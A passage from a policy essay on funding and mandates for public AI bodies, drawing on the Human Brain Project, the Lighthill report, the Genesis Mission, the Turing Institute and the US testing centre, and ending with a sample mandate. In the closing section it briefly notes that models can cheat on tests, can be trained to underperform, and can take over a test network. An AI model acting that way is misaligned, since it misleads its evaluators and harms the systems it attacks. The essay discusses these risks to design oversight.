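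Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, said that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". In Ebell's account, somebody in a meeting would ask for more exciting wording, the proposal's promises would grow, and then everyone, including the scientists, would repeat them. Critics of AGI mandates fear the same cycle of exaggeration, which can start even when the scientists are honest.

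The Human Brain Project began in October 2013. Within nine months, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed a protest letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (Abeles, Aertsen and colleagues, 2014). They objected that the project's approach had been narrow from the start and had narrowed further when its leaders cut a neuroscience subproject and its 18 laboratories. The funding in question was about €100 million a year, half from the Commission and most of the rest from national funders. If a review couldn't fix the project, the signatories wanted the money to go to individual scientists' proposals, possibly through the European Research Council. They pledged to boycott the project's partnership grants if the Commission refused.

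In March 2015, a mediation committee of 27 scientists, with two dissenting, agreed with the critics on almost every point. It found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that divided money among 112 institutions, and that board members' own projects had benefited from its decisions. The committee also wanted the leaders to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

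The project replaced its three-member executive with a governing board of 22, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*. It also restored the cognitive research it had cut and shifted its focus towards tools for other neuroscientists. Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the letter, doubted at the time that the new board would make much practical difference.

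*The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project*, in Research Professional News, reports that the project had spent around €600 million when it closed in September 2023. The European Commission seems to have paid at least its half of the planned €1 billion. The shortfall came mainly from the national funders, whose reluctance Research Professional News had reported in 2015.

The project did not produce a simulated human brain, as Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* notes, but it did produce much else. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, praise a detailed three-dimensional brain atlas, brain-like computer chips that outside researchers can use, and EBRAINS, a shared platform for the project's data and software. They count more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. One of the project's models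 simulates an individual patient's epileptic seizures to help surgeons plan operations, and was in a clinical trial when they wrote.

Pipa and colleagues, an expert panel that reported to the Commission, generously describe the project's goal as building research infrastructure, which it did. The original grant proposal also aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The panel acknowledges that the brain is still not fully understood and that work linking single cells to behaviour is at an early stage.

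They also don't address what the protesters' alternative would have yielded. European Research Council grants typically run for five years and are worth roughly €2 million, so the EU's funding, which the panel put at €607 million, would have paid for about 300 research groups. Each group would have needed to publish ten papers to match the project's output, which is a modest target. Papers are a crude measure, though, and 300 separate groups would probably not have joined up to build one atlas or shared platform.

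The grants were also probably not the real alternative. The money came from a programme meant to support industry and new technology. Without Markram's proposal, the Commission would probably have given it to one of the other four finalists, and neuroscientists might have received nothing. Anyone who claims that an AGI institute would take money from better science likewise needs evidence that the better science would otherwise have received it.

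The two flagships also had different aims. The graphene project had to find commercial uses for a known material, and it avoided the troubles of the brain project, which depended on basic knowledge that nobody had. The American BRAIN Initiative began in the same year and faced similar doubts, but its organisers spent a year letting scientists define the programme in public workshops, then had many teams compete for grants. A laboratory that must build AGI by a fixed date resembles the brain project. A body that tests AI models is more like the graphene project, because the models already exist.

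### Britain cuts AI, then tries to rebuild it

Governments can also err by withdrawing support. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of British university science, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey AI. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a middle category, mainly work on general-purpose robots, that was supposed to connect the other two. He thought reasonably well of the automation and the brain models, but the robots disappointed him. He wrote in his 1973 report that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

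Lighthill's main technical argument was about the "combinatorial explosion". A program that plans by trying out possibilities works in a toy world, but in a real one it soon has too many to try. If a robot has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. He was right about the programs of the time. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out the study of intelligence as a problem in its own right, whether or not it helped factories or brain science.

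In the usual story, the council then stopped most AI funding and British AI research was set back by a decade. Some of this is well documented. Edinburgh had built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, and the work wound down soon after the report. Jim Howe, who later ran Edinburgh's AI department, remembered a collapse of confidence among funders and academics that lasted about ten years. Geoffrey Hinton took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had trouble finding funding in Britain and went to California, and Canada later recruited him.

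Jon Agar shows in *What Is Science For?* (2020) that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, so his report partly reflected doubts the council already held. Quarrels at Edinburgh had also been splitting the country's largest group. Researchers there still did good work, and in 1977 they produced a fast version of the programming language Prolog that spread around the world. Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), largely from American evidence, that the field kept growing through the 1970s.

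Hinton's case is ambiguous too, since neural networks were out of favour almost everywhere and he might have struggled in Britain even without the Lighthill report. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who left because of it. It is safer to say that Britain lost some talented people and its lead in robotics than that it lost AI as a whole.

The rebuilding came ten years later. Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed British ministers, who launched the Alvey programme in 1983 with £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from government. It paid companies and universities to work together on microchips, software engineering, user interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a phrase that let officials fund AI without naming it. The Japanese project that prompted this spending was built around logic programming, which Edinburgh researchers had helped to develop.

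The committee behind Alvey had warned that a shortage of skilled people would limit what money could achieve. Independent evaluators later found that the programme had taught companies and universities to collaborate but had not made the British computer industry competitive. Most of the £350 million went on things other than AI, and the threat from Japan would have prompted some response anyway, so the full sum can't be counted as the cost of Lighthill's mistake. But the episode suggests that a programme a council can end in one budget round takes much longer to replace, because new students must first finish their doctorates and gain experience.

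This asymmetry is a reason to keep a small group going when enthusiasm fades, but not to keep everything. Lighthill's scepticism about general-purpose robots in 1973 was reasonable. Giving Freddy's builders ten times as much money would probably not have produced a useful household robot, but a council could have kept a core of researchers at modest cost and let them change direction.

### AI for science in the United States

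The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the largest current alternative to a general-intelligence mandate. It funds AI as a tool for other sciences. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's challenges cover childhood cancer, the electricity grid and 150 petabytes of data from NASA's telescopes and spacecraft, among others.

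The Department of Energy announced 278 projects on the same day. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, puts the department's contribution to the awards at just over $250 million, far less than the $5 billion that some reports treated as the projects' budget. The largest award is $60 million over three years for AI in nuclear energy. The Pentagon's pledges are bigger, at more than $200 million for fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion for 2027.

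In October the Department of Energy announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million and six first-phase projects, and reported a first-year total of 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The title refers to super intelligence, but the awards fund work such as simulating a fusion device and designing enzymes.

Companies have also promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A credit usually costs the donor less than its face value, particularly if the chips would otherwise have been idle, so the opportunity cost of this contribution is probably well below $2.4 billion.

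Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that the government's $5 billion share would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Asked at the same hearing about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he didn't know the details. Some of the $5 billion may be work that agencies had already planned and have now relabelled, which neither adds research nor displaces any, but some must come at the expense of other research. The White House has published neither a breakdown nor the number of years the pledge covers.

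The President's budget request for 2027 would cut NSF by nearly 55 per cent, to $4 billion, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration proposes massive budget cuts to science*. The one-year cut of almost $5 billion would be about as large as the Genesis pledge. The request would also cut NSF's basic AI research by 32 per cent, while applied AI research at the defence and energy departments would grow. If the roughly $700 million that NSF invests in AI each year were also cut by 32 per cent, the loss would be $224 million, not far below the Department of Energy's funding for its 278 projects.

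Congress may not agree. For 2026, it gave the five agencies covered by the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the President requested. For 2027, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators have backed cuts of 20 per cent to NSF and 17 per cent to NASA's science programmes, while the Senate's drafts contain modest increases for both. The funding deadline is 11 December, so the amount of displacement is still undecided.

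The shift from basic to applied research matters as much as the totals. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies rarely pay for research driven by curiosity alone, so they are unlikely to make up for public cuts. Its example is the atomic clock, which came from civilian research in atomic physics and later made satellite navigation possible. If that is right, moving public money towards applied AI moves it closer to what companies already fund. The argument is stronger for chip design than for childhood cancer, since chip companies have good reason to pay for AI that designs chips.

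Genesis also provides some evidence that money is scarcer than willing researchers. It drew more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), and about one in 18 succeeded. Thousands of teams were evidently willing to do this work but lacked the money. Some may have applied because their usual grants had dried up, and others may have added AI to a project they would have pursued anyway. Still, a funder of AI for science has less need than a testing institute to hire people away from other employers. Universities lead 168 of the 278 awards and national laboratories lead 87 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*), and most of the researchers can change topics without changing employers.

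If AGI is decades away, Genesis is much easier to justify than a general-intelligence mandate. A better model of a fusion device is useful whatever happens to AI, and a fusion engineer can tell whether it works. The overall aim of doubling America's research output is vaguer, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

If AGI comes soon, the comparison is closer. A specialised model that takes three years to build may by then be worse than a general model anyone can rent. New data should stay useful for longer. One of the October projects, led by the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. A more capable AI would probably make better use of that database than today's AI can.

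None of the challenges on the White House's list is to test or control advanced AI itself. The American body closest to Britain's institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director in July, three months after his appointment. A government could therefore spend $5 billion on AI for science and still have little idea whether the next model was dangerous. AI for science and AI testing may compete for the same specialists, but they don't compete much for money, because a testing institute on the British scale would cost less than 2 per cent of the Genesis pledge each year.

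### How much spending pays under any timeline

Supporters of an early start reasonably reply that some spending is useful whether AGI arrives in three years or in thirty. The examples usually cited are skill in testing models, access to computing power, and training. If most of a body's budget went on such things, the opportunity-cost objection would be much weaker. Published figures allow a rough check of whether this is the case for each of the three types of body.

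| Body | Cost | Part that plausibly pays under any timeline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | About £19 million for 100 technical staff | 29% |
| EPSRC's planned laboratory | About £58 million over six years, counting its computing | About £18 million of computing and £2 million of training | 34% |
| A builder at the frontier | About €10 billion a year | About €300 million for 1,000 researchers | 3% |

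The first row is based on the institute's top salary plus a third for pensions and taxes. It underestimates the useful share, because money spent on building test networks should also count, and the institute's priority access to public supercomputers is not part of its budget. The second row values the laboratory's 12 million chip-hours at $2 each and counts the rest of the £40 million, after the two research grants, as training. The third assumes a generous €300,000 per person.

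The builder does badly because it would spend most of its money on computing to train models that newer ones soon replace. Other scientists could use its chips if the project stopped, but European scientists have shown no sign of needing €10 billion of computing a year. The pilot of RAISE, which exists partly to give scientists access to computing, has €107 million.

Training is a weaker example than its supporters suggest. A British doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 will finish around 2031, after the date in the current Metaculus estimate. Courses of a few months for working engineers would bring benefits sooner, though many who took them would then leave for companies. Computing belongs on the list only if the government can lend the chips to someone else when plans change, as EPSRC has reserved the right to do for national priorities.

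Spending that is useful under every timeline can still fail the opportunity-cost test, since a university computing centre or a hospital's security team would be too. Advocates still have to show that testing AI models does more good than these alternatives. The AI Security Institute's December results strongly support their case, because few people outside the companies could have run those tests.

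The reply also supports particular purchases more than it supports an institution. Universities can train people and a national computing centre can lend chips without a mandate that mentions general intelligence. Testing unreleased models is different, because developers have given very few outsiders access to them. This testing is the best reason for a dedicated public body to hire scarce researchers, including some of the 60 who would otherwise have stayed at their universities.

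## Reviewing the mandate and changing it

Qualified researchers are scarce, and they are more likely to join a public AI body if they expect its work to continue. A professor who joins gives up a secure post, and a specialist from a leading company may give up most of their pay. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the government will close the body or change its purpose, the chance that it continues with the same purpose for four years is 41 per cent. With a yearly risk of 5 per cent, that chance is 81 per cent.

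The evidence can change a great deal in four years. An institute still relying on the hacking exercises of May 2024 would learn almost nothing from them about the models of December 2026, and the Metaculus forecast for general intelligence has twice moved by about three and a half years since early 2025. A drafter therefore has to make some parts of a mandate hard to change and others easy, and decide who may change each part. Britain and the United States have each redirected a national AI institute since 2025, in quite different ways.

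### The Alan Turing Institute

The Turing's broad remit had official approval until recently. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* describes an expert panel's assessment of the institute's first five years. The panel saw clear value in a national institute and advised UKRI to give it sustained core funding, with conditions about governance. Jean Innes, then chief executive, said the panel had recommended another five years of funding. The government had just announced a £100 million grant for work on health, the environment, and defence and national security.

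Peter Kyle's letter of July 2025 put defence ahead of the other two, but he asked for it to be only "a core" of the institute's activities, which left room for other work. A few weeks later the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went much further. According to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*, the centre argued that the institute had spread itself too thin across health, the environment and ethics, had neglected defence, and had fallen behind the frontier of AI research. It wanted the government to replace the whole board and appoint a chief executive with defence experience.

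Innes and the chair, Douglas Gurr, replied to Kyle on 15 August. They agreed to do more defence work but said they would continue with health and the environment where this served the government's aims and the interests of private and philanthropic funders (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). The same month, whistleblowers complained to the charity regulator that the leadership had misused public funds, created a toxic workplace and failed to deliver the institute's mission. Innes then stepped down. Two long-standing professors and the chief technology officer had already left.

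In October the institute launched a new programme that still included health and environmental work, and appointed a former air commodore to review its role in defence. Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, describes the 78 projects that had ended as cut "or completed", so some may have finished on schedule.

This compromise lasted about six months. In April 2026 UKRI's midterm review panel judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory" and recommended a single purpose with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The panel also recommended changes to how the institute was run, including clearer priorities, stronger governance, a return to outside scientific advice, important partners on the board, and an agreed way to measure value for money. UKRI gave the institute until September to produce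 a plan and a set of critical success factors, which independent assessors would then examine.

The two reviews, about two years apart, reached very different conclusions, but that doesn't mean the Turing's research got worse. "Strategic alignment" means fitting the government's priorities, and a new government had changed them. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* notes that ministers had been urging the defence focus for some time. The panel may have agreed with them on the merits, or it may have taken their priorities as the standard, and better science can't protect an institute from that kind of judgement.

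### Why the remedy was defence

After the Turing fell behind frontier research, one option was to give it a mandate to catch up, perhaps with general intelligence as the goal. Kyle, the think tank and the review panel all preferred defence, probably for practical reasons. The Turing's grant averages £20 million a year over five years, and Anthropic was recently spending on computing at about 1,500 times that rate. Britain also had the AI Security Institute to study the most advanced models, and EPSRC was planning a separate laboratory for fundamental research. Defence work often needs secret data and staff with security clearance, so companies and ordinary universities find it harder to do. Its users could also tell the funder fairly soon whether the Turing's work had helped.

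Those who defended the wider programme had good arguments too. Innes and Gurr thought the institute should do research that industry or a single university could not or would not do, and some health and environmental work passes that test. The Turing was developing digital copies of patients' hearts for the National Health Service and a more accurate weather forecasting system. A narrower institute might lose money from outside funders interested in such subjects. Secrecy would also make it harder to publish and to work with foreign researchers. A heart specialist can't easily become a defence analyst, so the institute would lose skills that might take years to replace. The Human Brain Project's leaders took the same risk when they cut cognitive research, which they later had to restore.

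The case for fewer projects was still strong. At one point the Turing had 104 of them, and £20 million a year split equally would have given each about £190,000, enough for perhaps one or two researchers. The case for making defence the single purpose was weaker, since a health or climate institute would also have had a clear focus. In practice the new purpose may be broader than it sounds. "National resilience" could cover floods, epidemics and power cuts, so a director who wanted to keep the weather forecasting probably could.

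### An American institute with three names

The US AI Safety Institute was easier to change than the Turing. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in 2023 by administrative decision. Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* pointed out that it had only $10 million for fiscal 2024 and lacked formal congressional authorisation. A commerce secretary could therefore remake it without a vote in Congress, and in June 2025 Howard Lutnick announced that he was doing so.

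The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticized "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The renamed centre would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

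| Name | Date | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Test advanced models and assess measures to make them safer |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Test models for demonstrable security risks, assess foreign AI and resist foreign regulation |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | Nearly the same text, with "SI" in place of "AI" |
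| Center for AI Security and Innovation | Proposed in a House bill, June 2026 | Would have a basis in law |

People disagreed about how much the 2025 change mattered. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) says the government "dismantled and repurposed" the institute, and *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the renaming "more than cosmetic". MacKenzie, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A draft press release from May supports MacKenzie's reading. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), it gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before.

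The testing work continued, so "dismantled" is too strong. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with the company Scale AI, and the agreement continued through both changes of name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the result, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so the partnership still served a public purpose.

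The duty to resist foreign regulation is a more serious change. A centre with that duty has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in an American model if a foreign regulator could use the finding. The phrase "demonstrable risks" also leaves less room for studying dangers that no model has yet shown. The second renaming, which followed President Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", changed much less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost exactly the same duties as before.

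### The centre in late 2026

The centre's budget has stayed small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, though IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. The two figures probably explain why published comparisons with Britain differ. The British institute's £66 million is about $89 million, nearly nine times the first figure and six times the second. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the smaller ratio and adds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. It also notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that the American centre found. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do what the Trump administration's AI Action Plan expects of it.

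The leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the President might bring the centre more money.

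The centre still publishes some work. On 24 November it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task. The public can comment until 22 February 2027. But guidance on how to test is less sensitive than test results. In late November, the model assessment on the centre's home page covered GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June.

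Congress may give the centre a firmer legal basis. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write it into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on specialist technical staff. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill would also let the commerce secretary study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the department (House Science Committee, 2026).

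If a statute had set out the centre's duties, Lutnick could not have rewritten them alone. He or his successors could still have changed directors, and stopped publication unless the law required it. The first change of name followed an election and the second followed a presidential order. No published review of the centre's work prompted either change, and a clause requiring a review when the evidence changed would not have prevented them.

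### Moving the work outside government

Wallsten, an economist who runs the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, responds to such reversals by proposing a research institution that no government could redirect. Leading AI companies and foundations would endow it with about $250 million, and it would spend about $12 million a year on 14 resident scholars and a visitor programme. The donors could not take the money back, sit on the board or veto decisions. The trustees' terms would be staggered so that nobody could replace them all at once, and the institution would be based away from Washington.

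Wallsten takes RAND's early work on nuclear strategy as his model. Over about 15 years, RAND and affiliated researchers developed ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Wallsten thinks AI policy lacks a comparable vocabulary, and notes that "AI safety" has at least four meanings. The scholars he envisions would study how companies and states compete, whether safety rules change their behaviour, and what an international agreement could verify. They would not need access to unreleased models.

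This arrangement would protect the scholars' independence better than housing them in the Commerce Department would. But Wallsten overstates how badly governments have done. He says Britain's AI Security Institute suffered a "similar fate" to the American one, but ministers have since promised it more money, and the prime minister used its advice. Universities aren't always safer. In 2024, after years of administrative friction, Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on AI and other large risks.

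The fund would also have to earn 4.8 per cent a year above inflation to last for ever, because it would spend $12 million a year from $250 million. If it earned 4 per cent above inflation, it would run out after about 46 years. At that rate of spending, a testing institute with the same budget as Britain's would need an endowment of nearly $1.9 billion. It would still have to persuade developers to give it access, without a government's support.

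The larger drawback is weaker accountability. Voters can remove a minister who misuses a public institute, but they couldn't remove Wallsten's trustees, and no committee of Congress would control the budget. Wallsten acknowledges that RAND had enormous influence without democratic oversight, and that its assumption that people behave rationally contributed to grave mistakes in Vietnam. He also admits that founders shape an institution long after they leave. Many of his institution's founders would be the companies whose conduct it studied. His rules would stop those companies from punishing the scholars later, but the companies could still help choose the first board.

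He proposes outside reviews, and would have the institution revise or abandon its design if its work hadn't informed any decision by a policymaker or company within five years. The test is clear, but the trustees would apply it themselves. The protection against a hostile government would also prevent anyone from cutting off a mediocre institution's money if its trustees ignored a bad review.

Some options fall between an endowed institution and a unit inside a government department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre sponsored by the Commerce Department. An outside organisation runs such a centre under a long-term agreement, traditionally for up to five years at a time, and the sponsoring agency reviews the need for it before renewing. The laboratory's mandate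 would be easier for elected politicians to correct than an endowed institution's, and harder for a single secretary to rewrite than that of a unit inside a department. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund outside evaluators, because companies currently test their own models or choose who does.

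### A sample mandate

A government that keeps its AI body public can still limit sudden changes. The following mandate is for a small testing institute in a parliamentary country.

> The Institute shall measure what the most capable AI systems can do and how they fail, whoever builds them, and publish its findings. Only Parliament may change this purpose. The national academy of sciences shall appoint a panel to review the Institute every four years, and the minister shall publish each review and respond to it within 90 days. The panel shall also review the Institute within six months if: (a) an AI system working alone takes over the panel's defended test network in five of ten runs; (b) the median of three named forecasts of general intelligence moves two years from its level at the last review and stays there for three months; or (c) more than a fifth of the Institute's technical posts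 are vacant for a year. The Institute shall close if a scheduled review finds that another body could do its work better and a second panel agrees a year later, unless Parliament votes to keep it.

The purpose in clause 1 doesn't depend on general intelligence. A separate schedule that the staff can update could list the abilities to test. A minister who disliked the findings could get round the clause by cutting the Institute's funding or appointing a compliant director. The Institute could meet its duty to publish with bland summaries, or withhold embarrassing results on security grounds. The panel should therefore see everything the Institute withholds and report how often it withholds results.

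Under clause 2, the academy chooses the reviewers because a minister could pick people who already agreed with the government. Academies have interests too, and a panel of professors might favour university research over testing. The four years between reviews give a recruit time to finish a substantial piece of work. Xavier recommends reviewing AI governance arrangements every three or six months. That suits test methods and safeguards, but an institute that had to defend its whole purpose that often would have trouble hiring. The Institute might also save its most impressive results for the months before a review, so the panel should examine all four years.

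The hacking trigger sets a higher bar than the UK institute's December test, in which nobody defended the network. The panel controls the network because an institute that wanted a bigger budget could build one that was easy to hack, and an institute that feared a review could build one that no model could hack. A developer could avoid the trigger by withholding its best model or training it to do badly. It could also train a model on the test until the result meant little. Scale's head of policy gives this as a reason for governments to keep their own unpublished tests. Models can also cheat, so the panel should read the records of each run before counting a success.

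With this trigger in the mandate, the Institute might concentrate on hacking and neglect biology or persuasion. Wallsten thinks national testing institutes generally have this weakness, choosing work they can measure over work that may matter more. The panel could reduce the problem by replacing the test at each review without saying in advance which ability the new one will measure.

The mandate uses forecasts only to trigger a review. Each forecast keeps its own definition of general intelligence, and using the median of three limits the influence of any one. The two-year threshold is a compromise. On the Metaculus forecast alone, it could have triggered two extra reviews since early 2025, which is already a lot. But the current median is less than three and a half years away, so forecasts could hardly move early enough to meet a much larger threshold. A minister could choose forecasters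 who rarely change their minds, and people who wanted a review could try to move a forecast with few participants. The panel should therefore choose the three forecasts itself and exclude any in which the Institute's staff take part.

The hiring trigger would reveal an institute that was largely unstaffed. The easiest way to defeat it is to cut posts, since an institute with 20 posts and 20 staff passes however much work it has. Managers could also fill vacancies with inexperienced people or count staff on short loans from companies. The panel would need to compare the number and seniority of the staff with the work that Parliament expects. If the Institute still couldn't hire, the panel might recommend higher pay or a merger with a body that could.

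None of these triggers changes the budget by itself. Xavier favours triggers that automatically impose tighter controls when a dangerous ability appears, which makes sense for the use of AI in a tax office or a court. But automatic funding would give the Institute a reason to raise false alarms. A review avoids this, but ministers might publish an answer and do nothing. Parliament could reduce that risk by debating every answer.

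The closing condition depends on whether the work still needs a separate body, because a fixed end date might fall just when the Institute was most useful. A hostile minister could try to meet the condition by giving the Institute's money to a rival body, then pointing out that the rival did better. The second panel makes this slower and more visible. The Institute's managers might refuse to share methods so that nobody else could do the work, but the duty to publish makes that harder. Staff would have at least a year's warning of closure, which is more than the American centre's staff had before either change of name.
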